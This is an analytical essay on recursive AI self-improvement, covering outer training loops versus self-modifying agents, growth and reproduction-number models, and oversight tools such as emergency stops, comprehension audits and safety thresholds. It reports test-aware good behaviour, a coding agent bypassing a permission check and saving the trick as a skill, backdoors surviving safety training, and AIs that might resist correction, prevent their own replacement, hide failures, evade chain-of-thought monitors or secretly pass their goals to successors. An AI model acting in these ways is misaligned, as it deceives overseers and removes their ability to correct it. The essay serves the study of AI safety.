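Yudkowsky's replies to other commenters show what he assumed about the AI. One commenter doubted that you could replace parts of a complex program while it runs. Yudkowsky answered that an AI with insight into its own algorithms wouldn't make changes by random testing. He conceded that a poorly written AI without that insight would gain much less from changing itself and would "probably stay inert". Another commenter asked whether a human who edited the genes that build brains would be doing the same thing. Yudkowsky expected slow returns, because people barely understand how genes affect brains, brains are a messy starting point, and each cycle takes 18 years.

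His case for a sudden takeoff therefore relied on the AI understanding itself, improving itself in short cycles, and being able to remove every bottleneck.

Today's outer loops mostly lack self-understanding, as Lermen pointed out. They can still work without it because a developer can find improvements by experiment, though trial and error takes more resources. For example, Weco's outer agent found seven improvements in 99 attempts.

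Cycles are longer in an outer loop. Yudkowsky's AI could install its new memory algorithm and use it immediately, whereas a change to pre-training has to wait months for the next large model. But engineers can start using a faster kernel or a better scaffold within days, so a developer's long cycle contains many shorter ones.

The distinction most weakens the assumption about bottlenecks. A company needs chips, electricity, data and permission to build, and it can't override a planning authority. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of at least 20 American data centre projects that local opposition stopped in the first three months of 2026. But a company can get around some bottlenecks by using revenue from better models to buy more chips, which a program editing itself on a fixed computer can't do. Cunningham and colleagues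 include this economic feedback in their fullest model, though they expect it to work more slowly than feedback through software.

### Did the conclusion ever depend on self-rewriting AI?

Nate Soares, who worked with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks people have misread the old argument about recursive self-improvement. In the 2022 post *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, he and Bensinger describe the opponents MIRI faced around 2008. The futurist Ray Kurzweil expected computing to keep improving at its old rate even after AI could help with AI research. Others thought AI could never get far beyond humans. Recursive self-improvement was an answer to both. On this reading, the argument's important conclusion was that sufficiently smart AI will quickly leave humans far behind, not "expect seed AI".

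Soares and Bensinger accept that Yudkowsky's best guess before deep learning was a seed AI, a small and clean system that its builders understood. They now think that AI might become dangerous before it does much self-improvement. They also count AlphaZero as support for the conclusion. This DeepMind program became far better than people at Go and chess by playing against itself. It is good evidence that a machine can quickly pass human ability in one field, but its training procedure was fixed and did not get better at producing such programs. AlphaZero therefore supports the claim about how far AI can go more than the claim about compounding.

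Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that this still missed his disagreement with MIRI. He saw improving AI as one human activity among many, and expected AI to surpass people at it at roughly the same time as at other work. He guessed that AI would by then already be superhuman at 15 to 60 percent of tasks. AI would take over some parts of AI research while people still added value in others, so progress would accelerate over years. Firms could share the improvements, as they share research now.

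Christiano described a picture he attributed to MIRI, in which early AI can improve only some parts of its design and soon runs into diminishing returns. A single innovation then pushes the system past a critical point, where each improvement leads to more than one further improvement, and progress takes off before the rest of the world has changed much. Christiano instead expected AI development to pass that point well before takeoff, and without drama, because growth would still be slow by human standards. In his view, you could therefore forecast takeoff from the trend in ordinary research.

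Soares answered that he didn't regard recursive self-improvement as the crux. He expected sudden jumps for other reasons, mainly that humans had crossed some threshold that chimpanzees hadn't. He also conceded that he or Yudkowsky had probably confused the threshold for self-improvement with other thresholds in the past. He thought self-improvement would be easier to start in a clean design than in a "huge opaque model", the kind companies now build.

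One commenter disputed the post's history. MIRI's predecessor, the Singularity Institute, had said on its website around 2006 that it intended to build a seed AI, and Yudkowsky jokingly called it the "Institute for Carefully Programmed Intelligence Explosions" in a 2011 debate. The commenter concluded that self-improvement had been part of the institute's plan as well as a way to win arguments. He seems to be right, and the post oversimplifies the period. But the institute's argument could still apply to kinds of AI it didn't plan to build, so this history doesn't show whether the conclusion holds for an outer loop.

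Christiano also made a prediction that can now be partly tested. He expected that by the time AI doubled the pace of AI research, similar systems would be producing at least hundreds of billions of dollars of value a year in other fields, with about $1 trillion as his median. METR estimated that in October 2026 Anthropic was progressing at nearly double its earlier pace, mostly because of AI. Yet Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. AI may be speeding up AI research more than it is helping the rest of the economy, which would fit the MIRI picture. But METR studied only one company, and large gains in a tenth of firms, or among consumers, could still add up to hundreds of billions of dollars.

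### A simple model of an outer loop

A small model can show when an outer loop accelerates. Let *S* be the level of AI software, and let *R* be all the research effort that has gone into it so far. Suppose that

*S* = *R*ʳ,

where *r* measures the returns to research. Suppose also that AI systems do all the research, and that the amount they do each month is proportional to *S*.

To double *S*, researchers have to multiply *R* by 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new effort as the one before. But after a doubling, the AI researchers also get through twice as much work per month. Each doubling therefore takes

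2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the previous one. If *r* is greater than 1, this factor is less than 1 and the doublings speed up. If *r* is less than 1, they slow down, even though AI is doing all the work. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| Returns *r* | First three doublings (months) | Time for ten doublings, about a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 6, 5.3, 4.8 | 38 months |
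| 1.05 | 6, 5.8, 5.6 | 52 months |
| 1 | 6, 6, 6 | 60 months |
| 0.95 | 6, 6.2, 6.5 | 71 months |
| 0.7 | 6, 8.1, 10.9 | 27 years |

With *r* = 1.2, the doubling times never add up to more than 55 months, so the equation reaches infinity in under five years. No real system can do that, so something the model leaves out would have to stop the growth first. The middle rows support Christiano's point about thresholds. The process slows down at *r* = 0.95 and runs away at *r* = 1.05, but the two are hard to tell apart for the first couple of years.

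The model does not require a system to change itself. *S* can be the level of a series of successors, each trained from scratch, with weights that stay fixed once it starts work. If *r* stays above 1, this outer loop runs away without any inner self-modification. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that systems able to automate the whole development cycle could set off such a runaway even without additional chips.

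An outer loop can also bring a large speed-up without causing runaway acceleration. Suppose a company's software used to double once a year, and automation adds so much research labour that the next doubling takes one month. With *r* = 0.7, the following doublings take about 1.3, 1.8, 2.4 and 3.3 months, so the company makes five years of progress in ten months. But the tenth doubling takes more than 14 months, so after a little over three years progress is slower than it was before automation. Measurements from the first few months would show a large speed-up, but its size wouldn't reveal that it was going to fade.

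Good's 1965 argument also has a gap here. He thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines. Cunningham and colleagues point out that it may not, because ideas can become harder to find faster than the machines get better at finding them.

### Compute, training time and remaining human steps

The model treats research as pure thinking, but AI researchers also have to run experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs, with the rest going to experiments. If the number of chips is fixed, adding AI researchers may mostly lengthen the queue for chips. It is unclear how far extra thinking can replace experiments, and one attempt to estimate this from company data was inconclusive.

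Better algorithms may also need bigger training runs before they pay off. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case. Let *A* be the quality of the algorithms and *T* the training compute, and suppose that capability is

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*.

If *T* stops growing, *C* can't exceed *T*², however good the algorithms get. Evidence suggests that past algorithmic progress favoured large models. But researchers may have looked for algorithms that suit large models because they expected more compute every year. If compute stopped growing, they could look for a different kind of algorithm.

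People still do some of the steps. OpenAI reported in its autumn update that its agents succeeded on their own in 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35 percent of those that involved launching them and 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that runs models for users. When the company asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30 percent of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40 percent of its headcount. The researchers evidently find the agents very valuable, but even when an agent makes a person much more productive, the loop can't continue until that person has done their part.

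Uneven ability of this kind can produce what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose training has two stages that use the same amount of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cuts the compute that stage needs to almost nothing, the total falls by only about half. Progress speeds up while the stage is improving and then stalls, unless AI has meanwhile learned to improve the other one. Some stages, such as kernel optimisation, also have a natural limit on how far they can be improved.

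### Delay, closure and rising difficulty

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, puts several of these missing pieces into one condition. Suppose an AI system becomes slightly better at research than it would otherwise have been. Burtsev asks whether that small advantage grows or shrinks as it passes through later development cycles. The answer depends on

R_AI = *χ·a* / *σ*.

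Here *a* is how much a gain in AI's research ability raises the productivity of later research if none of the gain is lost. The closure, *χ*, is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, training and deployment and reaches a successor. The hardening rate, *σ*, is how quickly further progress gets harder. Burtsev calls the result a reproduction number, and it works like the one for an epidemic. Small gains multiply from cycle to cycle if the number is above 1 and die away if it is below 1.

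Burtsev's closure, *χ*, is different from loop closure, which is the share of steps that run without human decisions. *χ* can be high at a company where people review every change quickly and well, and it is low in a fully autonomous process if most of the output fails the tests or never reaches the next model. Removing people from the loop therefore helps only if they were losing or delaying good work.

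More money, staff or chips can speed up progress without changing the reproduction number, so fast progress doesn't show that a loop is amplifying itself. A loop whose reproduction number has only just passed 1 may also look like ordinary acceleration.

The delay *τ*, the time it takes for an improvement to lead to better research, limits how fast gains can multiply but doesn't affect whether they do. However much research a company does, a small advantage can't grow faster than ln(R_AI)/*τ* a year. If the reproduction number R_AI is 1.5, the advantage takes at least 1.7 times the delay to double, which is about ten months for a six-month delay and 12 days for a one-week delay.

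For takeoff speed, the most important difference between inner and outer loops is how soon an improvement can be used. An agent can use an edit to its own scaffold within minutes, while a new pre-training method has no effect until a new model is trained with it. With the same reproduction number, inner self-modification would run away far sooner. But the reproduction numbers are unlikely to be the same. In the protein-kernel experiment, changes to the scaffold alone soon stopped helping, which in Burtsev's terms means that *σ* rose quickly. Nobody has built a system that can safely redesign its own weights in minutes, which would combine the short delay with more room to improve.

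Burtsev also simulates several futures, assuming that progress gets harder as AI nears the limit of the current research approach and that the delay is half a year. He places AGI (artificial general intelligence, or broadly human-level competence) halfway to that limit and ASI (superintelligence) 80 percent of the way. He sets the baseline so that AGI would arrive in 2050 without feedback, in line with a survey of experts. The peak reproduction numbers below follow from his formula.

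| Strength of feedback, *a* | Peak R_AI | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to ASI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

These aren't forecasts, because nobody has measured *a*, *χ* or *σ*, and Burtsev chose values that would give different kinds of behaviour. In the second row, ASI arrives about 22 years earlier than it would without feedback, even though the reproduction number never gets near 1. In the last row, the transition from AGI to ASI takes less than six months, and then the loop dies down as it nears the limit. A new research approach could raise the limit and restart the loop.

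Burtsev's model also applies to several developers at once. Suppose each of two laboratories has a reproduction number of 0.6 from its own loop and gains another 0.5 from the other's advances, through published papers, shared software and staff who change jobs. Neither laboratory could have a runaway takeoff alone, but the pair could, because their combined number is 1.1. Such a takeoff would not come from a single self-improving system. Hanson, who expected growth to be spread across many firms, would find this easier to accept than a takeoff inside one machine.

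### Is the feedback strong enough now?

Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate for today's AI. They ask whether progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stayed fixed. In their model it would if

(returns to research) × (extra research effort from better AI) × (extra capability from better algorithms) > 1.

Each factor is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1 percent change in another. The researchers put the returns to research, which correspond to *r* in the simple model, at about 1, because algorithms have become roughly three times as efficient each year while research effort has also roughly tripled. A value of 1 is the borderline in the simple model, but that model assumes that research effort grows in step with software, and that assumption needs checking.

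They estimate the last factor at about 6.5, using the relationship between training compute and Epoch's Capabilities Index. The middle factor would then have to be greater than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each additional point on the index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to the newer model would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

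The best available figure is lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. Anthropic's staff have since estimated a fourfold gain, or about 9 percent a point if spread evenly. Even this is probably too high for research as a whole, so Cunningham and colleagues conclude that feedback is not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, though it seems to be getting stronger. Going from 9 to 15 percent would take less than a doubling, whereas Naam thinks the loop must become 5 to 10 times stronger.

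The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that productivity rose evenly across the 16 points. Suppose, for illustration, that it had gone from twice to four times its original level over the last four. Each of those points would then have raised productivity by about 19 percent, already above the threshold. The 18-month average is consistent with that. In a note for METR, two of the researchers call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

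METR's assessment of Anthropic came after this estimate. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up there but can't explain why it has lasted. This makes a one-off jump less likely. It doesn't show that the loop has passed the threshold, because feedback below the threshold can also double the pace of progress and sustain that pace for some time. thezvi notes that a naive extrapolation puts full RSI less than a year away. This assumes that returns will hold up, which is the point in dispute.

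An acceleration could also be narrow. AI might get much better at optimising code and passing AI research benchmarks, but not at work whose results are hard to check. Those gains would be enough to keep the loop going. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. Mathematics and software might then advance very quickly while the rest of the economy changed slowly. A narrow system could still discover something with wide effects, such as a way for models to learn from far fewer examples.

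### Lossy and distributed improvement

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert calls the present process "lossy self-improvement" because AI helps to improve AI, but friction uses up part of the gain in each cycle. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, list him among those who say that AI now contributes to frontier research on its own but takes only the low-hanging fruit. They compare an agent that optimises an algorithm to an apple-picking robot that soon picks all the apples it can reach, after which you have to climb the tree for the rest.

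Losses slow a loop down, but they don't by themselves determine whether it runs away. In Burtsev's formula, a loop that loses 60 percent of each gain has *χ* = 0.4. Its reproduction number is 0.8 if *a*/*σ* is 2, so gains die out, but 1.2 if *a*/*σ* is 3, so they multiply. The same question remains open in the apple tree analogy, because the next robot may be taller. The outcome there depends on whether each generation can reach enough new fruit to support building the next.

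In *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, the engineer Eric Drexler contrasts the "legacy view", in which one system makes itself smarter, with what he sees happening, in which people use many specialised tools to build better tools. His example is automatic differentiation. Researchers once had to work out by hand the formulas for adjusting each new kind of neural network. After software took over that job, many more people could try new designs. The software isn't a self-improving agent, but it made AI research faster, including research on better software.

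Drexler expects this process to continue until AI can do every kind of research task, and he says only the timing is uncertain. He thinks the change would be revolutionary once every bottleneck is gone, though removing any one of them brings only a small change. On this account, distributed improvement could still be fast, but a takeoff in one isolated machine is less likely because the gains come from many tools, people and organisations that depend on each other.

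Experts disagree about how much this process differs from ordinary technical progress. At a July 2025 workshop held by the Georgetown research centre CSET, views of AI's growing role in research ranged from the beginning of full automation to a mundane extension of existing software tools.

### The September 2026 paper

The most prominent recent warning is about an outer loop. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) lists among its authors the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. It defines an intelligence explosion as years of AI progress compressed into months or less. This is a weaker condition than a runaway in the mathematical sense. The *r* = 0.7 example, in which a company made five years of progress in ten months and then slowed down, would satisfy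 it.

The feedback that Chan, Winter and colleagues describe comes from copying AI systems that can do research. Only a few thousand people work on frontier AI research today. Once AI can do that work, companies could run enough copies to add the equivalent of millions more researchers. The copies would help build better successors, which would enlarge the workforce again, and no copy would have to understand or edit itself. The team thinks preliminary evidence suggests that this feedback could overcome diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate. But according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), which relays a report by Axios, they acknowledge that limits on hardware, incomplete automation or diminishing returns could slow an explosion or prevent it.

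A million copies may be worth much less than a million researchers. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam reviews experiments with groups of agents and finds that adding agents helps solve many problems sooner but does much less to solve harder ones. He admits that the data are limited and that agents may get better at dividing up work. If he is right, research labour grows more slowly than the simple model assumes. For example, if effective research labour grew with the square root of the software level *S*, each doubling of *S* would raise it by only 41 percent, and a runaway would require *r* above 2 instead of above 1.

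## What the distinction changes for alignment and oversight

A fast takeoff is much more dangerous if the systems it produces have the wrong goals. Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers intend. It can fail each time a developer trains a successor in an outer loop, but with inner self-modification it can fail at any edit, possibly when nobody is watching.

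### A base case and an induction step

A successor trained from scratch starts with new weights, so the old model's alignment training doesn't carry over. The developer can reuse the training method but has to check again that it worked, this time on a more capable system.

The alignment researcher Leo Gao has compared aligning a chain of AIs, each of which builds the next, to a proof by induction. The base case is that the first AI is aligned. The induction step is that each AI can create and align its successor. If both hold, every AI in the chain is aligned. Gao was considering a scenario he considers unlikely, in which today's models need only a little more capability to start such a chain. In that scenario, he thinks the base case is nearly solved, because current models mostly try to do what people ask. After that, the outcome depends on how well each model aligns the next one, since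 people no longer do that work.

OpenAI's plans rely on a supervised version of the induction step. In proposals published in September 2026, the company said it wanted automated researchers, supervised by humans, to use each generation's abilities to make the next one safer and easier to align.

Even the base case is open to doubt, because a model may behave well only when it recognises a test. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) cites Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Mythos Preview. In about 1 percent of transcripts, the model mentioned that it might be in a test, but probes of its internal activity found signs of this awareness in 29 percent. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signal, misaligned behaviour rose modestly, so some of the good behaviour seems to have depended on recognising the test.

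A proof by induction also needs every step to hold with certainty, whereas real alignment work succeeds only with some probability. Suppose each generation has a 99 percent chance of aligning the next. If failures are independent, the chance that ten handovers in a row succeed is

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904,

or about 90 percent. With 95 percent per generation it falls to 60 percent, and with 99.9 percent it rises to 99 percent.

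Failures are unlikely to be independent. If every generation uses the same alignment method, and the 1 percent is the chance that this method has a fatal flaw, then either all ten handovers work or none does, and the chain still has a 99 percent chance of success. But alignment may also get harder as systems become more capable. If the chance of failure starts at 1 percent and doubles with each handover, the chain has a 72 percent chance of surviving five handovers and only an 18 percent chance of surviving seven. Once one generation is misaligned, it may also deliberately give its successor the same wrong goals.

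The calculation also leaves out repair. If people notice half of the failures and retrain the model before it builds anything, each handover is effectively 99.5 percent safe, and the chance of ten safe handovers rises to 95 percent. Lermen worries that a strongly superhuman system could hide its failure and prevent its own replacement, so nobody could go back to an earlier model.

Successive systems may form a branching network rather than a single chain. One person who replied to Gao expected this, with some systems getting more resources than others. The systems best at obtaining resources would then produce the most successors, and those systems would not necessarily be well aligned.

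### How flaws pass from one generation to the next

*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* examines how one system's failure can reach later ones. It compares two coding agents that find the same trick for bypassing a permission check. One uses the trick once and keeps no record of it. The other saves it as a reusable skill, scores well with it and applies it to later jobs. If a developer then trains a new model on records of those jobs, the model may learn the trick too, and a flaw that started inside a self-modifying agent could reach a successor through the outer loop.

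Deleting the saved skill at that point wouldn't remove the habit from the new model. Cleaning the training data may not be enough either. *Evolutionary Safety* cites experiments on "subliminal learning", in which a model picked up a trait from another model's output even though nothing in that output visibly expressed it. In other experiments, hidden behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into a model survived later safety training. Each experiment covered a short sequence of training steps, so the results show how flaws can carry over, but not how often they would build up over ten generations.

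The taxonomy sorts risks by where the change is stored or takes effect: an agent's memory and skills, a model's weights, the tests and feedback, the hardware, or the procedure that produces updates. The tests matter especially because a flawed test can approve the same kind of mistake in every generation. If a developer revises the test using outputs the test has already approved, it can become even worse at catching that kind of mistake.

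The way to detect this is to keep one test fixed. If *r* is the measured rate of some unsafe behaviour, *J*\* the fixed test and *E*\* the fixed conditions, the change from one version to the next is

Δ*r* = *r*(new version; *J*\*, *E*\*) − *r*(old version; *J*\*, *E*\*).

A positive result means the new version is less safe by that test, even if it passes its own generation's test with a better score. The result doesn't show which update caused the change. Finding the same flaw in several successors doesn't prove that they inherited it, because they may all have learned it from a common source.

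### Does a system that changes itself keep its goals?

According to the online post that distinguished easy from hard RSI, hard RSI carries no danger of misalignment because the system modifies itself instead of creating a successor. But unchanged goals are part of the post's definition of hard RSI, so the claim is true by definition and gives no evidence about whether a real system could keep its goals.

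Lermen argues in his 2025 article that an AI that understood its own workings would probably know how they encode its preferences, so it might preserve those preferences more easily through an upgrade. Automated researchers working on opaque models would face the same alignment problem that people do, and each generation could drift further from the original goals. In his example, less capable AIs design the practice tasks for a more capable successor, which learns to exploit flaws in the tasks instead of doing them properly.

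Lermen's argument depends on self-transparency, but the weights of current self-modifying systems are not transparent to them. An agent that edits only its scaffold keeps the dispositions in its weights, but some of what people want from it is usually in its standing instructions, which it can edit. An agent told to ask before deleting files might remove that instruction because asking takes time and lowers its score. Changes to weights are riskier still. *Evolutionary Safety* cites studies in which fine-tuning for harmless purposes weakened a model's earlier safety behaviour, and others in which narrow training changed how a model behaved on unrelated tasks.

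Nate Soares expects self-improving systems to be harder to align. His view and Lermen's can both be right, because a system can keep its goals without having the right ones. A system that preserves its goals perfectly also preserves any mistakes in them, and might resist people who tried to correct it. Training each successor afresh creates more chances to lose good goals, but it also lets the developer try repeatedly to fix mistakes.

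### The obstacle to trusting a successor

Even a system that fully understood itself would need a reason to trust its next version. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in 2013 using "tiling agents", which approve successors built on the same principles as themselves, much as identical tiles repeat across a floor.

Their agent takes an action only if it can prove, in a formal system *T*, that the action serves its goal. Suppose it considers building a successor that follows the same rule and also uses *T*. It doesn't know in advance which actions the successor will take, but it knows that *T* will have proved each of them good. To approve the successor, it therefore needs the principle that

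if *T* proves a statement, the statement is true.

Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, rules this out because if *T* can prove this principle for a particular statement, it can also prove the statement itself. If *T* could prove the principle for every statement, it could therefore prove every statement, including false ones. This means a consistent agent can't approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does.

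An agent that reasons in system *T* can approve a successor that uses a weaker system. But that successor can approve only a successor with a still weaker system, so each generation has less reasoning power. An agent that rewrites itself faces the same obstacle, because it too has to trust its future version's reasoning without knowing each conclusion.

Researchers have found partial ways around the obstacle, such as using probabilities instead of proofs. Today's models don't act on formal proofs, so the theorem doesn't imply that their goals will drift. But it does show that a system can't assume its successor is reliable just because they share a design and a goal.

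### Would AIs help to slow development?

The post on hard RSI also draws the hopeful conclusion that an AI in the outer loop has a reason to help people solve alignment and slow the race. If the AI can't align the successor it is helping to build, the successor may destroy it along with humanity.

This assumes, as the post acknowledges, that the AI cares a good deal about its own survival. A model that doesn't mind being replaced has no such motive, and developers have good reason to train models not to resist it. A model that cared about people could still want to slow down for their sake, but caring about people is already much of what alignment is meant to achieve.

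The AI would also have to recognise that it can't align its successor, and see cooperation as its best option. It might instead secretly try to give the successor its own goals. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) treats this as a risk, and mentions AI systems inside major companies that could manipulate how their successors are trained and deployed. An AI with bad goals might even ask for a delay to work out how to pass them on, so a request to slow down is poor evidence that the AI is aligned.

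One cooperative AI could not do much alone. If a model at one company warned its developers and they stopped, rivals could continue with models that gave no warning. The argument identifies a possible shared interest between people and present AI systems, but it is too uncertain to serve as a safeguard. It also fails for a system that can modify itself without losing its goals, because its next version would not threaten those goals.

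### Where people can intervene

An outer loop needs chips, training runs and a new model, so people can stop it at several points, but inner self-modification may not pass through any of them.

| Step | Outer loop | Inner self-modification |
|---|---|---|
| Starting | Staff approve a training run and assign chips to it | The agent may start an edit on its own |
| Reviewing | Engineers can examine the training code and data | A person sees the edit only if the agent's permissions require it |
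| Testing | The developer can evaluate the new model before using it | The agent may run its own test, or none |
| Putting to use | The company decides on internal deployment and release | The edited version may take over immediately |
| Undoing | The company can return to the previous model | Someone can restore an earlier copy, if the agent couldn't alter it |

The left-hand column describes what a developer can do, though a company could automate any of these steps. The right-hand column describes an agent with broad permissions. In published experiments such as the Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE², researchers added the missing stopping points by keeping the tests and the acceptance rule out of the agent's reach.

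The most important boundary to protect is the one between an agent's ordinary tools and the procedure that decides which skills it keeps. One unsafe skill affects the tasks that use it, but an agent that weakens this procedure can let through many unsafe skills later. People therefore need to control changes to the procedure, even if they let the agent edit its ordinary tools freely.

Some safeguards work for both outer and inner self-improvement. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes protections during research, internal deployment and external deployment. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI trains models without an internet connection, and that work stops automatically if a monitor detects that a model has got online. For research workloads, the company can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of giving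 the order. This emergency stop can be used whether the model is training a successor or editing itself, but a person or a monitor first has to notice a reason to use it.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 percent to its compute needs. A company racing its competitors has an incentive to cut the cost of that extra compute.

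### More output than people can read

The outer loop's stopping points help only if the people there understand what they are approving. Lermen argues in his 2026 paper that automated research will produce far more than people can review. He imagines 10,000 agents that each produce about 1,000 tokens (roughly words) a second, or nearly 10¹² tokens a day in total. A thousand researchers reading 40 hours a week would get through about 10⁸ words a day, so the agents would produce roughly 10,000 times as much as the researchers could read. If the number of agents grows with the world's AI computing capacity, which has doubled every seven months, that ratio would reach about a million in four years.

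At that rate, the agents would produce 350 million tokens during the 35 seconds that OpenAI allows for a stop. The thousand researchers would need three or four days to read them.

People don't need to read everything that agents produce. A laboratory director doesn't watch every experiment, and most of an agent's output is failed attempts. Reviewing only the changes that agents propose for the next model would be far less work, but it wouldn't reveal a good idea that an agent had deliberately tested badly and then rejected. So reviewers would still depend on some system to choose what they read, as those who check flagged transcripts at Anthropic already do.

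Lermen doubts that AI can do this filtering reliably. Monitors often read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, but models don't always write down the reasoning that matters. Researchers are also developing models that reason in internal numbers instead of words, and an automated researcher told to improve efficiency might adopt such a method. An AI monitor must be trustworthy, which requires somebody to have already solved part of the alignment problem. People also tend to stop checking a process carefully after it has worked a few times.

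Lermen expects automation to help capabilities research more than alignment research. A program can check whether a new model solves more coding problems, but no comparable score exists for whether the model is honest when nobody is testing it. Researchers also still disagree about what some alignment goals mean. Automation can help with some alignment research, as Anthropic's agents showed by doing very well on a problem with a clear score. But their result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, which supports his point that the measurable part of alignment may not matter most.

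### Comprehension audits

A proposal from October 2026 would test whether people still understand the research they are responsible for. In Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, the subject of the audit is the staff's knowledge. It would work roughly as follows:

1. An independent auditor chooses a piece of work, such as a change to the training recipe, and studies it.
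2. The people responsible get short notice of a meeting, so that they can't learn the material just to pass.
3. For about 90 minutes, they explain what the change does, why they made it and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display things, but not to answer.
4. The auditor gives a pass, a conditional pass or a fail.
5. After a fail, the company has to pause every release that depends on the work, including internal use, until the staff can show that they understand it.

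After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose its authority to release anything. At least one person has to understand each important part of the design, code and process. Nobody has to explain the trained model's behavior beyond what the field as a whole can explain.

The method relies on sampling. If staff don't understand a share *f* of the work, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is

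1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

With *f* at 25 percent, 17 audits give a 99 percent chance of finding at least one badly understood change, but with *f* at 5 percent, it takes 90 audits to reach the same chance. A small number of audits can therefore detect a widespread loss of understanding, but could easily miss a single badly understood change that matters a great deal.

Bodkin and colleagues studied open-source AI projects from 224 organisations to find out whether human attention to code is already declining. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183 percent. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36 percent of the early 2024 rate for changes with traces of AI use, and to 46 percent for other changes. About 80 percent of changes without traces of AI use still got a human review, the same share as before. In the full sample, the share fell below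 30 percent for accounts that submit changes in bulk using automated tools. Fewer comments per line don't necessarily mean that reviewers understand less, since AI may produce longer code with fewer obvious faults. These projects may also differ from the leading laboratories. Still, the figures are consistent with accounts from some laboratory staff, including an OpenAI researcher who wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more.

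No laboratory has tried a comprehension audit. Auditors who need a company's permission for access may hesitate to fail its staff, and a company under pressure may weaken the rules. Staff could also understand a change thoroughly and still miss a hidden goal in the resulting model, because the audit deliberately excludes model internals.

The audits suit an outer loop better than inner self-modification. In an outer loop, somebody usually directed the work and accepted the result, so the auditor has someone to question. An agent that rewrites itself overnight may have made a hundred changes that no person accepted. The auditor could question whoever started the agent, and an honest answer would probably result in a failed audit, but the edited version would already have been running for hours.

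### What the safety thresholds count

The leading developers have published frameworks that name capability levels at which they should take stronger precautions. Their thresholds for AI research and development mostly depend on how much human work a model could replace or how fast progress has become.

Anthropic's policy, in the version that took effect on 8 July 2026, has a threshold that can be reached in two ways. A model reaches it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The company also reaches it if AI capabilities are improving, or look set to improve, at twice both the rate it would expect without major help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it saw before such help. For this second route, automation must plausibly be a substantial cause. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration,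 a condition that comes about as close to testing for recursion as any of these thresholds does.

Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that "double" refers to the pace of progress, not to researchers' productivity. If more compute and better algorithms together have the same effect in a normal year as multiplying compute by 9, doubling the pace would mean a factor of 81. METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold acceleration in October therefore puts the company close to this part of the threshold.

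The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets the Critical level for AI self-improvement at a superhuman research-scientist agent, or at a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. At that level the company must have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. This matters for an outer loop, where the model may do its most consequential work before release. But a fivefold acceleration is a much higher threshold than Anthropic's, so a loop that doubled the pace of progress could stay well below it. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* also objects that the framework doesn't define "superhuman research-scientist", and that self-improvement was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 system card without an outside evaluator. OpenAI said in August 2026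 that it was rewriting the framework.

Google DeepMind's earlier framework flagged models that speed up AI development so much that society may struggle to manage the risks, according to the summary *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3 for AI Risks*. The company published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in April 2026. This version combines machine learning research and misalignment into one risk area and still relies mainly on the company's own judgement, according to an outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Combining them makes sense for an outer loop, because a misaligned model is more dangerous if it also helps to build its successors.

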